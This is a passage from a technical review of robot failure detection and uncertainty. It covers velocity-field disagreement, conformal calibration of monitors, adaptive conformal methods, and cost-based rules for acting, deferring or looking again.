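This replaces the average distribution with comparisons between two versions at a time. Each comparison would still require the probability of individual actions, which is also expensive to compute. The main theorem avoids this by expressing the divergence through the velocities v₁ and v₂ that turn noise into actions:

D(p₁ ‖ p₂) = ∫ s/(1 − s) × E‖v₁(x, s) − v₂(x, s)‖² ds, with s running from 0 to 1

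The points x are the ones the first version passes through on its way from noise to an action. Both versions start from the same noise, so the divergence is zero at s = 0. It then grows at a rate that depends on the difference in velocity multiplied by the difference in the slopes of the two log-densities. With the usual training paths, the difference in slopes is s/(1 − s) times the difference in velocity, which produces the square and the weight. The theorem holds for exact velocity fields, which trained networks only approximate.

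The software generates an action with one copy and, at several values of s, computes the velocity the other copy would give at the same point. It squares the difference between the two velocities, applies the weight and adds up the results. A difference at s = 0.9 counts nine times as much as the same difference at s = 0.5, because less noise remains to obscure it.

Suppose both copies have learned that a mug can be grasped from the left or the right. Their sampled actions vary widely, but both copies give nearly the same velocity at any given point, so the velocity-field disagreement (VFD) is low. If the mug has an unfamiliar shape, one copy may steer towards the handle and the other towards the rim, making the VFD high.

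The score is useful for ranking situations, but it is not a probability or even an estimate of the mutual information in bits. With two equally plausible versions, the mutual information cannot exceed 1 bit however much they disagree, while the divergence between them has no upper limit.

### How well disagreement separates fruit from failure

Römer, Seeliger and colleagues compared VFD with four other detectors on Push-T, LIBERO-Plus and the physical tasks with new background objects. They set every threshold using successful episodes in familiar conditions, 20 per task in simulation and 10 on the physical robot. Thresholds set this way limit false alarms in similar episodes, but they don't limit missed failures. The table shows the simulation results.

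| Detector | Failures caught, Push-T | Successes left alone, Push-T | Failures caught, LIBERO-Plus | Successes left alone, LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VFD | 38% | 89% | 92% | 66% |
| logpZO | about 19% | 87% | 99% | 37% |
| RND | 15% | 86% | 99% | 35% |
| ACE | 23% | 86% | 75% | 75% |
| STAC | 13% | 97% | 65% | 75% |

The results for the two detectors that use observations fit the opening argument. On LIBERO-Plus, where every scene was altered, they flagged almost all the failures but also most of the successes. On Push-T, where the conditions were familiar, they caught fewer than one failure in five.

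Averaged over the three environments, VFD had a balanced accuracy of 72%, 8 points above logpZO, the next-best method. It raised no alarm in 81% of successful episodes, compared with 58% for logpZO and 54% for RND.

VFD's advantage was smaller with real fruit. Its balanced accuracy on the physical robot was 73%, and the published averages imply about 71% for logpZO. VFD caught 60% of the failures and flagged 13% of the successes, while logpZO caught roughly 93% and flagged 51%. Over the 152 attempts, VFD would have given about 40 correct alarms and 11 false ones, and logpZO about 62 and 43. An operator who has to check every alarm in person might prefer VFD, but catching the extra 22 failures could matter more if the robot handles hot pans. The test used only one threshold for each detector, so a lower threshold for VFD might narrow the gap in failures caught.

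VFD added 89 ms to the 170 ms that the policy needed to generate an action chunk. The robot planned a new chunk only once a second, so it had time for both. Comparing a single sampled chunk at a single value of s cut the extra time to 32 ms but lowered balanced accuracy from 73% to 70%. Using four copies instead of two raised balanced accuracy to 78% but added 251 ms. Adding random noise to the weights of the first copy avoids training a second, and gave a balanced accuracy of 68%.

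Römer, Seeliger and colleagues left out SAFE because it needs labelled failures, and they tested RND and ACE separately, without FIPER's rule for combining them. The evidence therefore does not show whether VFD is better than SAFE, FIPER or ActProbe. Scores from separate papers can't be used to rank the methods either, because the tests differ. ACE's balanced accuracy on Push-T was 71% in the FIPER study and 55% in the study by Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, which used a different policy, test conditions and threshold.

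### Failures on which the copies agree

The main weakness of disagreement as a warning of failure is that the copies can agree on actions that do not work. This presumably happened on Push-T, where the policies failed in about 160 of every 200 episodes and VFD missed about 100 of those failures.

Like other ensembles trained on shared data, the copies can make the same mistakes, and copies of the larger policies also start from the same pretrained network. If no demonstration shows how to recover from a slipped grasp, both copies may carry on to the plate with an empty gripper. In a simulation by Gu and colleagues, OpenVLA missed a grasp and still went on to the placing movement. SAFE flagged this failure on a task it had not been trained on. A detector trained on failures can learn that an empty gripper moving towards a plate is a sign of failure, even when the policy moves smoothly and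 its copies agree.

Chance can also cause failures that disagreement between the copies does not reveal. A flow-matching policy starts from random noise, so it may occasionally produce a poor action in a situation it has learned well. The copies' velocities may still agree closely along the whole path to that action.

### Alarms that come too late

An alarm raised after an object slips from the gripper can stop the robot from continuing the task without it, but can't prevent the drop. In examples from SAFE's physical test, the alarm came after the policy had frozen or the object had left the gripper. VFD's physical test allowed one new score per second. A mug dropped from one metre reaches the floor in less than half a second, so it could land between scores.

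Adding up scores over the whole episode delays the alarm further. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, STAC usually raised its alarm after a successful attempt would have ended. Römer, Kobras and colleagues found that a running total sometimes improved accuracy, but mostly because failed episodes last longer. Using only the latest step raised the alarm sooner, but brief unfamiliar moments set off many false alarms. As a compromise, they used a window of recent steps.

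Speed alone is a poor measure of a detector. On LIBERO-Plus, logpZO's correct alarms came at an average of 13% of the longest episode's length, compared with 32% for VFD. But logpZO also flagged nearly two thirds of the successful episodes, so its early alarms were weaker evidence of failure.

Computation also adds to the delay. STAC took 1.45 seconds per step to generate and compare 256 samples, while logpZO took at most 0.04 seconds. For this reason, Xu and colleagues left STAC out of their tests on the physical robot.

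### Choosing what to demonstrate next

Epistemic uncertainty measures how much a model could learn from more data, so it may be better suited to choosing new demonstrations than to predicting failures. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues first checked whether VFD, computed from the first camera images alone, was higher for tasks on which a policy did badly. On ten long LIBERO tasks, the rank correlation between low uncertainty and success was 0.71, 0.53 and 0.44 for three policies, compared with 0.62, 0.48 and 0.27 for the best alternative. They call this calibration, but these correlations measure only ranking, as do those for generated video.

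Their method for collecting demonstrations, SAVE, repeats four steps:

1. Compute the VFD for many possible starting arrangements of every task, and average it for each task.
2. Choose a task at random, with a higher probability for tasks with a higher average.
3. Ask a person to demonstrate that task from its most uncertain starting arrangement.
4. After a batch of demonstrations, fine-tune both copies on a mixture of old and new data.

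The random choice in the second step prevents the whole batch from going to a single task. Without old data in the mixture, the policy could lose skills it already had.

On a physical robot arm that learned three tasks, SAVE reached an average success rate of 47% after 150 demonstrations. Choosing the same number of demonstrations at random gave 39%, and the other two methods did worse. Each evaluation had 30 attempts, with partial credit for completed stages, so the 8-point gap could be partly due to chance.

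The simulation results were similar. With SmolVLA on the long LIBERO tasks, SAVE needed half as many demonstrations as random selection to reach the same success rate. Most of the gain came from choosing tasks by uncertainty instead of at random, which raised the success rate by 11.1 points. Choosing the starting arrangement by uncertainty added 3.4 points.

SAVE can still lead a demonstrator to spend time on the wrong tasks. If a task looks simple in the first image but proves difficult when the gripper touches the object, the copies agree at the start and the method gives the task a low priority. SAVE also scores each task separately, so it does not account for how a demonstration of one task might improve the policy on another.

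## Guarantees that must hold over a whole episode

A monitor checks its score at every step, so even a rare false alarm has many chances to occur. Suppose an episode lasts 300 steps, and the threshold produces a false alarm at 1% of the steps in successful episodes. If the steps were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a successful episode would be

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

If false alarms occurred independently at 1% of steps, a robot that stopped at every alarm would almost never finish a long episode. In practice, neighbouring steps resemble each other, so false alarms cluster. If the score stayed above the threshold either for a whole episode or not at all, the chance of a false alarm during an episode would be only 1%. The false-alarm rate per step is therefore a poor guide to the rate per episode, which matters more to someone who has to restart the robot.

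Dividing the permitted error among the steps works no matter how the steps depend on each other. To keep the error rate per episode below 5%, the error rate at each of the 300 steps can be at most 1 in 6,000. But conformal prediction would need 5,999 successful episodes to guarantee that rate at a single step.

### Treating an episode as one case

Conformal prediction requires exchangeable data, and the frames of one episode are not exchangeable because their order matters. If a robot drops a mug, for example, shuffling the frames could show the mug on the floor before it falls. Whole episodes can be exchangeable if the policy and the way the scene is reset stay the same, and each episode then counts as one data point.

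Each episode needs a single score, and the simplest choice is the highest value the monitor reaches during it. The monitor raises an alarm exactly when this maximum exceeds the threshold, so dependence between steps within an episode doesn't affect the guarantee. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues set their thresholds for velocity-field disagreement this way. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) does the same for a two-armed robot after smoothing the scores, but warns that correlated data, hardware wear and sensor drift break the guarantee. Wear and drift are more serious than correlation within an episode because they make later episodes differ from earlier ones.

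### A threshold that changes during the episode

Scores often start low and rise when the robot touches something, so a constant threshold that suits the grasp may be too lenient during the approach. A functional conformal band treats the whole curve of scores as one case and produces a threshold for every step. Xu and colleagues build it as follows:

1. Divide the successful calibration episodes into groups A and B.
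2. From group A, compute the mean score μ(t) at each step and a scale s(t), which can be larger at steps where successful episodes vary more.
3. For each episode in group B, find the largest scaled excess over the mean, D = max over t of (score(t) − μ(t)) / s(t).
4. Use the conformal rank rule to choose a threshold h from these values of D.
5. Raise an alarm when score(t) > μ(t) + h × s(t).

Suppose the mean is 2 during the approach and 6 during the grasp, with scales of 0.5 and 2. If h is 3, the thresholds are 3.5 and 12, so a score of 5 triggers an alarm during the approach but not during the grasp. If a new successful episode is exchangeable with those in group B, its scores stay below the threshold curve throughout the episode with probability at least 1 − α.

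Römer, Kobras and colleagues compared this band with two alternatives for their FIPER monitor. One used a constant threshold on the maximum score, and the other set a separate threshold at each step without correcting for the number of steps. The table shows averages over their five environments and target false-alarm rates from 1% to 10%.

| Threshold | Guarantee for the whole episode | False alarms on successes | Failures caught | Time of alarm (share of maximum length) |
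|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Yes | 13% | 59% | 0.45 |
| Functional band | Yes | 16% | 72% | 0.47 |
| Separate for each step | No | 35% | 91% | 0.30 |

FIPER's main results, given in the previous section, come from the version with separate thresholds, which has no guarantee for whole episodes. Even the other two rows can exceed their targets, because the tests included altered conditions. Römer, Kobras and colleagues also trained and calibrated one of the scores on the same episodes, which they acknowledge the proof does not allow.

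### How many successful episodes a guarantee needs

Suppose we record the maximum score in each of ten successful calibration episodes, and a new successful episode is exchangeable with them. Each of the eleven is equally likely to have the highest score, so the new one exceeds all the others with probability 1/11, or about 9%. A threshold at the highest calibration score therefore guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 1/11, and no finite threshold can guarantee a lower rate without further assumptions. With 20 episodes the lowest guaranteed rate is 1/21, or about 5%, and a 1% guarantee needs 99 episodes. If an engineer requests a lower rate than the data can support, the conformal formula returns an infinite threshold, and the monitor never raises an alarm.

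Published monitors are often calibrated on too few episodes to meet these numbers. In a functional band, only the episodes in group B count towards the limit. Xu and colleagues aimed for a 5% rate, which needs 19 episodes in that group. They had plenty in simulation, but five of their eight physical set-ups had only 12 to 18. Römer, Kobras and colleagues calibrated their physical tasks with ten successes and averaged results over ten targets from 1% to 10%. Nine of those targets could not have been met even if all ten episodes had counted.

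The exact rank matters too. With ten episodes, setting the threshold at the ninth-lowest score, the uncorrected 90% quantile, guarantees only that the false-alarm rate is at most 2/11, or about 18%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses an uncorrected quantile and accordingly calls its error level approximate. *Foresight* (2026) computes the mean curve and the width of the band from the same episodes, so a new episode will tend to lie further from the mean than those episodes do.

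Even a correct limit of 9% holds only on average over the sets of ten episodes that engineers might have collected. If the threshold is the highest of ten scores, there is an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) that the monitor's real false-alarm rate exceeds 20%. To be 95% confident that the rate is at most 5%, engineers would need 59 successful episodes. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) uses this stricter kind of guarantee for a planner, because a robot normally keeps one calibration set for all its later decisions.

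### What a conformal alarm promises

The guarantee applies to successful episodes, and Römer, Kobras and colleagues state that it does not cover failure detection. A monitor that generated random numbers could satisfy a 5% false-alarm guarantee but would catch only about 5% of failures.

Suppose a robot succeeds in 800 of 1,000 attempts, and its monitor raises false alarms in 5% of the successes and detects 40% of the failures. The monitor raises no alarm in 760 successes and 120 failures, so 14% of the episodes without an alarm fail. The absence of an alarm lowers the estimated chance of failure from 20% to 14%, but the conformal guarantee provides neither figure. A calibrated forecast of success, which Francis-Meretzki and colleagues try to learn, would estimate that chance directly.

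Engineers can use the same rank argument to limit missed failures if they have recordings of failures. With 19 failed episodes, a threshold just below the lowest of their maximum scores misses at most 5% of new failures, if those resemble the recorded ones. But a threshold this low may also flag most successful episodes.

### From a conformal monitor to a safe robot

Inferring that a robot is safe because its monitor is conformal requires several premises that the proof does not supply, including that new episodes resemble the calibration episodes. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), which uses a functional band to monitor VLAs, notes that its guarantee depends on this assumption. It also tests the monitor on tasks that had no calibration episodes, which it describes as standard practice. The false-alarm rate on those tasks is therefore an experimental result with no guarantee behind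 it.

If new episodes resemble the old ones and the engineers applied the rank rule correctly, they can conclude that the monitor will rarely interrupt a successful attempt. To argue that the robot is safe, they would also have to show that it will succeed when the monitor raises no alarm. That does not follow, because 120 attempts in the example failed without an alarm.

Every alarm must also come early enough and lead to a harmless response. A guarantee about the whole episode does not specify when an alarm will sound, and stopping can itself cause harm.

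Finally, success has to mean that nothing harmful happened. If engineers count careless deliveries as successes, a monitor calibrated on that data will treat careless behavior as normal.

### When conditions drift

Weighted conformal prediction can correct for a known change in how often different conditions occur. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, describe the method, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced. Each calibration case x gets the weight

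w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

Suppose 80 of 100 successful episodes took place in daylight and 20 in the dark, but the robot will now work equally often in both. Daylight episodes get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and dark ones get 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The threshold then comes from the weighted scores. The effective sample size falls from 100 to about 64 by a standard formula, (Σw)² / Σw², so the correction makes the threshold somewhat less precise.

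The weights have to be known or estimated very accurately, and the scores within each condition must not have changed. If a new lamp causes glare that none of the dark episodes contained, reweighting those episodes will not help. Reweighting also cannot make up for a condition missing from the calibration set.

Robust conformal prediction instead widens the margin to cover every distribution within a chosen distance of the calibration distribution. *When Environments Shift* (2026) applies this approach to planning when traffic density, visibility or social norms may differ from those in the calibration data. The method requires a limit on the size of the change, but not knowledge of exactly what will change. A generous limit makes the robot cautious even when nothing has changed, but the guarantee no longer holds if the actual change exceeds the limit.

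Adaptive conformal inference (ACI), which Gibbs and Candès introduced, adjusts the margin after every observation. Let α be the target miss rate and αₜ the error level used to build the set at step t. Write errₜ = 1 if the truth falls outside the set and 0 otherwise. The update is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

With a target of 0.1 and a step size γ of 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045 and widens the next set. A correct set raises αₜ by 0.0005 and lets the next set shrink. If αₜ falls below zero, the set includes every possible answer and cannot miss, so αₜ never falls below −γ. It never rises above 1 + γ for a similar reason. These limits lead to a guarantee that holds for any sequence of data:

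|average miss rate over T steps − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

With α₁ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.60 after 300 steps and takes 18,100 steps, or half an hour at ten steps per second, to reach 0.01. This bound covers errors in both directions. For misses alone, the same proof gives the tighter bound (α₁ + γ) / (Tγ), which is 0.07 after 300 steps, so the average miss rate is at most 17%.

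A guarantee on the average miss rate does not limit how many misses occur in a row. Suppose a car predicts pedestrians' positions correctly for 200 steps on a quiet street, which raises αₜ from 0.1 to 0.2. If it then reaches a crowded crossing, up to 45 consecutive predictions could miss before the set includes every position. At ten steps per second, the predictions could be wrong for 4.5 seconds while the long-run guarantee still holds. The average miss rate is also 10% when nine sets contain every position and one contains none, although all ten are useless for steering.

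*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes ACI's guarantee as weaker than the standard one but valid under arbitrary changes in the data. Gibbs and Candès tested ACI on stock-market volatility. During the 2008 financial crisis, prediction sets with a fixed error level failed to cover the volatility of Fannie Mae, an American mortgage company. ACI's coverage stayed near 90%, with deviations about as large as chance alone would produce. They measured coverage over 500 trading days at a time, which is a much looser requirement than coverage over a robot's next few seconds.

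ACI also needs to observe the true outcome after each prediction. A car that predicts a pedestrian's position can measure the actual position a second later, but a failure monitor gets feedback only at the end of the episode. If the monitor stops the robot, nobody learns whether the attempt would have succeeded.

### Adjusting decisions instead of prediction sets

A set that covers the position of everyone in a square may make a robot wait for people who are nowhere near its route. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, instead adjust how boldly the robot acts:

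λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ε − ℓₜ)

Here λ is the boldness of the decision, ℓₜ is the loss the robot then observes, between 0 and 1, and ε is the permitted average loss. The robot becomes more cautious when the loss is above ε and bolder when it is below, at a speed set by the learning rate η. Uncertainty about a distant pedestrian has no effect unless it changes the loss.

The guarantee requires a level of caution, λ_safe, that brings the average loss down to ε or less within K steps, whatever happens. If λ starts no more than η below λ_safe, then after t ≥ K steps

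average loss ≤ ε + ((λ₁ − λ_safe)/η + K) / t

With ε = 0.05, λ₁ − λ_safe = 1, η = 0.1 and K = 10, the bound after 300 steps is 0.117. Lekeufack and colleagues acknowledge that such a safe level may not exist and that establishing one requires knowledge of the particular system. For example, a car boxed in by traffic may have no safe action left.

In simulation, a robot crossed a busy junction among pedestrians from the Stanford Drone Dataset, a collection of overhead recordings. The rule adjusted how strongly the planner avoided people, with a target average distance of at least 2 metres to the nearest person. The robot crossed faster than with ACI at every learning rate η tested. It collided with people when η was close to zero, because the strength of avoidance then barely changed. The bound is consistent with this, since dividing by a tiny η makes it very large.

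An average distance is a poor safety target because a robot that spends half its time 4 metres from the nearest person and the other half touching someone still averages 2 metres. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (2024) extends the approach to several robots that observe their losses after a delay, but the bound is still on the average.

### When the robot's own decisions change the data

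The pedestrians in the drone recordings could not react to the simulated robot. Real people step aside or hesitate when a robot changes course, so a new safety margin can change the behaviour that engineers measured to set it.

Binny and Dixit studied this feedback with simulated vehicles that predicted and avoided one another. They collected calibration data from planners that ignored prediction uncertainty, then added a conformal margin. They counted a miss when a vehicle's true position lay outside the predicted region. With two vehicles, only one used the margin, and the target miss rate was 15%. With three, all used it, and the target was 10%. Success meant reaching the goal in time without a collision.

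| Method | Misses, two vehicles | Success, two vehicles | Misses, three vehicles | Success, three vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | n/a | 57.0% | n/a | 24.5% |
| Calibrated once | 0.3% | 90.5% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| Recalibrated repeatedly | 12.4% | 96.5% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| Recalibrated, with predictor retrained | 4.1% | 97.0% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

The margin from a single calibration was too wide with two vehicles, and some episodes ended in deadlock, but it was far too narrow with three. An engineer therefore cannot correct for the feedback just by widening the margin a little.

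The remedy is to run the new planner, recalibrate on its data and repeat until the margin settles. Each update moves only part of the way to the new value:

new margin = (1 − γ) × old margin + γ × newly calibrated margin

Here γ is between 0 and 1. The method took four rounds of 250 calibration runs, and retraining the predictor required another 250 runs per round. Binny and Dixit prove that the process converges if each change in the margin leads to a smaller change in the next one. The safety guarantee applies only after convergence. With three vehicles, the margin began to change again after more than four rounds, so the value it had seemed to settle on was unstable.

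The table's miss rates are also shares of individual predictions, while the guarantee covers the largest error in a whole episode. If 11% of predictions miss and episodes are about equally long, at least about 11% of episodes contain a miss, and possibly many more. The table therefore cannot show that repeated calibration met its target per episode.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, aim for a guarantee at every update instead of only at the end. They calibrate under the current plan, then add a margin for the most that other people could change their behaviour in response to the next one:

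new radius ≥ q + β × (largest change in the robot's commands)

The radius is the distance by which a person may depart from the predicted path. The calibrated value under the current plan is q, and β limits how strongly people react. If the planner's commands also change smoothly with the radius, a single number κ can combine the two effects. When q is smaller than the old radius, the new radius is

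(q + κ × old radius) / (1 + κ)

With an old radius of 2 m, q = 0.8 m and κ = 0.5, the new radius is 1.2 m. Shrinking the radius directly to 0.8 m would leave no margin for the pedestrian's reaction to the changed plan.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues simulated a car and a pedestrian who moved away from it, deliberately using a predictor that did not account for this reaction. They aimed to keep 90% of the pedestrian's paths within the radius for the whole episode. The robust method met this target, with the radius settling near 0.78 m. With calibration from a single round, the radius was about 0.54 m and coverage fell to near zero. With recalibration but no extra margin, coverage also fell close to zero in the early rounds, then recovered. A path that left the radius did not necessarily lead to a collision, since the pedestrian was moving away from the car.

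The stronger guarantee requires a radius that is safe from the start and a trustworthy limit on people's reactions, which is much easier to derive for a simulated pedestrian than for a real one. It also requires many runs per update. The car simulation used 1,000. For a 90% target with 95% confidence in the calibration, the correction for sample size leaves no usable threshold with fewer than about 150 runs. The 95% confidence applies to each update separately, so it does not ensure that 20 updates in a row are all valid.

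In a second simulation, a quadcopter flew among five others, and the robust method reduced its radius from 8 m to about 1 m. But all the methods avoided every collision. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the other quadcopters, which had learned to avoid collisions and changed their behaviour little. The experiment is weaker evidence that the simpler methods are dangerous than that the robust method can become less cautious.

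Other remedies weaken the guarantee in different ways. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that reweighting old trajectories for a new policy gives coverage only on average over calibration sets. Online adaptation again controls only the long-run miss rate. The paper's own method, like that of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, relies on a limit on how much each update can change the scores.

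A monitor that only stops the robot is less exposed to this feedback. Until the first alarm, the robot behaves exactly as it would without a monitor, so the false-alarm guarantee still applies. The guarantee fails if engineers later recalibrate using only the successful episodes that the monitor allowed to finish. Suppose the first threshold interrupts 5% of the attempts that would have succeeded. Those attempts had the highest scores, and they are now missing from the data. A new 5% threshold set on the rest would interrupt almost 10% of would-be successes, and the tenth threshold set this way would interrupt about 40%. Engineers can prevent this by running some episodes with the monitor recording but not intervening, though the monitor will then not stop the robot's failures in those episodes.

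## Deciding whether to act, look again, ask or stop

A monitor that rarely interrupts successful attempts can still make a robot less useful if its interruptions cost more than the failures they prevent. The decision value of an uncertainty estimate is how much better the robot's choices are with the estimate than without it:

decision value = expected cost of the best fixed choice − expected cost of choosing case by case with the estimate

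If a robot must make the same choice on every attempt, its best option is to always act or always defer, whichever gives the lower total loss. Suppose a robot drops a mug in 10 of every 100 attempts, and deferring to a person always works. An uncertainty estimate correctly sorts the attempts into 80 with a 2.5% chance of a drop and 20 with a 40% chance. The table gives the total loss over 100 attempts, counting each deferral as a loss of 1.

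| Cost of a dropped mug | Always act | Always defer | Best use of the estimate | Decision value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 100 | 20 (always act) | 0 |
| 20 | 200 | 100 | 60 (act on the 80) | 40 |
| 50 | 500 | 100 | 100 (always defer) | 0 |

The estimate is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.83 in every row, but it changes the robot's action only in the middle row.

### The threshold rule

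If the chance of error is p, acting costs p × C_err on average and deferring costs C_def. Acting is cheaper when

p < C_def / C_err

If an error costs 20 times as much as a deferral, the robot should act only when the chance of error is below 5%.

This limit applies to each case, not to the average over the cases on which the robot acts. In the mug example, the robot could add five of the risky attempts to the 80 safe ones and keep its average error rate below 5%, but each of those five would have an expected loss of 8, compared with 1 for deferring.

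The rule needs probabilities that are right near the threshold. If the estimate is 3% when the true chance is 8%, the robot acts at an average cost of 1.6 when it could have deferred for 1. A score that only ranks cases can also work if engineers choose its threshold τ from recorded outcomes. Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle (2026), in *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy*, choose the τ that minimises

J(τ) = C_err × (error rate when acting) × (share acted on) + C_def × (1 − share acted on)

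The paper acknowledges that this formula assigns a fixed penalty to deferral and leaves out failures of the fallback, which is whatever happens when the robot does not act.

### Fallbacks that fail

Suppose the fallback itself fails with probability q, at a cost of C_fail. The threshold becomes

p < (C_def + q × C_fail) / C_err

If a person who takes over makes an equally serious mistake in 10% of cases, the expected loss from deferring is 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 3, and the threshold rises from 5% to 15%. Delay also raises the threshold. If help takes 15 seconds and each second of waiting adds a loss of 0.1, the loss from deferring grows by another 1.5.

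Engineers have to measure q on the cases the robot defers, because those are often harder than average. Fog that makes a car's software uncertain may also prevent a remote helper from seeing the road.

In traffic, stopping can cause a crash. Suppose a car's software detects something in the lane that could be a plastic bag or a solid object, with these illustrative costs:

| Response | Cost if it is a bag | Cost if it is solid |
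|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 0 | 100 |
| Slow down and keep looking | 1 | 5 |
| Brake hard to a stop | 8 | 1 |

Braking hard for a bag is dangerous because the car behind may not stop in time. The response with the lowest expected loss is to drive on when the probability of a solid object is below about 1%, slow down between 1% and 64%, and brake hard above 64%. If the car could only drive on or brake hard, it would switch to braking at about 7%, so it would brake hard between 7% and 64%, where slowing down is better.

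### Remote assistance and safe stops

Driverless taxis have no driver to take over, so their operators rely on remote staff and automatic stops. The operator Waymo explained in 2024 that a car in an unclear situation can send a remote worker its camera views and a question. The worker answers or suggests a path, but the car's software keeps control of the driving and can reject the suggestion.

This arrangement avoids steering over a delayed connection, but it depends on enough people being free. If 500 cars each ask one question an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds, about four people are busy at any time. If a citywide problem makes every car ask every five minutes, the service needs 50 people.

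On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put many traffic lights out. Waymo's cars can treat dark lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog, and the delays added to congestion. A staffing plan that assumes requests from different cars are independent will underestimate such peaks, much as a filter that assumes frames are independent underestimates its errors.

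In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) raise the same concern about robots in general, that deferring to humans too readily can overwhelm operators and add delay.

An automatic stop can also go wrong, because a fallback can depend on perception as much as the action it replaces. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres. Cruise later recalled the software because it could make a car pull over after a collision when it should have stayed still. Pulling over is usually safer than blocking a lane, but doing so safely here required knowing that nobody was under the car.

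### When the choice of estimator matters little

Gaus and colleagues tested how much the method of estimating uncertainty affects a robot's decisions, using three datasets of recorded human activity. Ego4D contains first-person video, and their version had seven classes. iAssist contains data from wearable motion sensors and gaze tracking, and has eight classes. GTEA has 20 classes. The fully trained classifiers were right about 63.5% of the time on Ego4D, 96.5% on iAssist and 46% on GTEA.

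The study compared seven uncertainty scores. Four were simple functions of the softmax probabilities, two used Monte Carlo dropout with 30 runs per input, and one used an ensemble of three models. The main measure of ranking was the Spearman correlation between uncertainty and error, which is positive when wrong answers tend to get higher uncertainty.

First, they trained classifiers on 5% to 70% of the data to see how accurate a classifier had to be before its uncertainty was useful. They counted the uncertainty as useful if the correlation was reliably above zero in all three training runs and varied little between runs. This happened at about 33% accuracy on GTEA, 58% on Ego4D and 70% on iAssist. These figures are approximate because the study used only five training-set sizes, and they differ so much between datasets that an engineer has to find the required accuracy for each new task.

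Meeting the standard does not ensure better decisions. When Gaus and colleagues removed half the frames from the GTEA recordings, the correlation was still 0.28, but their threshold left the error rate unchanged at 56%. Deferring the most uncertain cases should lower the error rate if those cases are wrong more often, so the threshold probably deferred almost nothing.

On Ego4D, the seven scoring methods led to nearly the same decisions. With thresholds adjusted so that each method acted on the same share of cases, the other six each agreed with softmax entropy on at least 97.8% of choices. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.647 to 0.673. The threshold mattered far more than the choice of method. Acting on only the most confident 10% of cases cut the error rate from 36.5% to 19.9%.

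Even that reduction would not justify acting when errors are expensive. At a cost ratio of 20, always deferring costs 1 per case. Acting on the most confident 10% costs

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 × 0.199 = 1.30

per case, so the robot would do better to defer everything unless some smaller group had an error rate below 5%. At a ratio of 5, acting on the most confident 10% costs almost exactly the same as always deferring.

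Gaus and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a robot had to turn left, go straight or turn right through a narrow passage. As the robot acted more often, its collision rate rose from 7.2% to 35.2%. When it acted equally often with different estimators, its collision rates were similar. The robot collided much more often when its fallback was to drive straight ahead instead of waiting, so the choice of fallback also mattered more than the choice of estimator.

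This simulation is highly stylised. It numbers the seven activities and chooses each manoeuvre by the remainder after dividing the activity's number by three, so the activities have no meaningful relation to the manoeuvres. The simulation turns classification errors into collisions, but it gives little independent evidence about real robots.

Other studies have found that the estimator does matter. Ren and Chandra reduced errors on questions about video far more by comparing different models than by varying the frames given to one model. This is compatible with the Gaus study, whose seven scores all came from the same type of network trained on the same data. A score that brings in new evidence can change many more decisions than one that combines the same evidence in another way.

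None of the seven scores would detect unfamiliar activities well. When Gaus and colleagues left a random fifth of the classes out of training, softmax entropy detected those classes with an AUROC of 0.49 on iAssist, 0.42 on GTEA and 0.35 on Ego4D. The Ego4D result is clearly worse than chance, although they describe the results as near chance. On Ego4D, the classifier's average top probability was 0.74 for activities left out of training and 0.66 for familiar ones, so a rule based on confidence would have let the robot act more often on unfamiliar activities.

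The study's results for degraded video are harder to interpret. Gaus and colleagues report an error rate of 11.5% on Ego4D when half the frames are missing, at a threshold that accepts 80% of clean cases. That is lower than the 19.9% error rate for the most confident tenth of clean cases, even though missing frames made the classifier slightly less accurate and barely changed its ranking. The threshold may have accepted very few degraded cases, or the 11.5% may be a share of all cases, including deferred ones.

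### What a second view is worth

A fixed set of recordings cannot show what a robot would have observed from somewhere else, so a study like this one can compare only acting and deferring. A real robot can often look again. The value of information is the expected saving from making the decision after the new observation z instead of before it:

value of information = min over choices of E[cost] − E over z of (min over choices of E[cost | z])

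Suppose a robot clearing a table estimates from its first view that a cup has a 20% chance of being full. The penalty is 20 for tipping a full cup and 1 for asking the person. Picking the cup up as if it were empty would incur an average penalty of 4, so without another view the robot should ask. It could instead move its camera and check again. The table compares a good second view, which is right 95% of the time, with a poor one, which is right 70% of the time, assuming that errors in the two views are independent.

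| | No second view | Good view | Poor view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the cup is full if the view shows it as empty | n/a | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| Best choice if the view shows it as empty | n/a | Pick it up | Ask |
| Best choice if the view shows it as full | n/a | Ask | Ask |
| Expected cost | 1 | 0.43 | 1 |
| Expected entropy | 0.72 bits | 0.23 bits | 0.65 bits |

The good view is worth 0.57, so the robot should move if the penalty for moving is less than that. The poor view reduces the expected entropy but is worth nothing, because the robot will ask regardless of what it sees.

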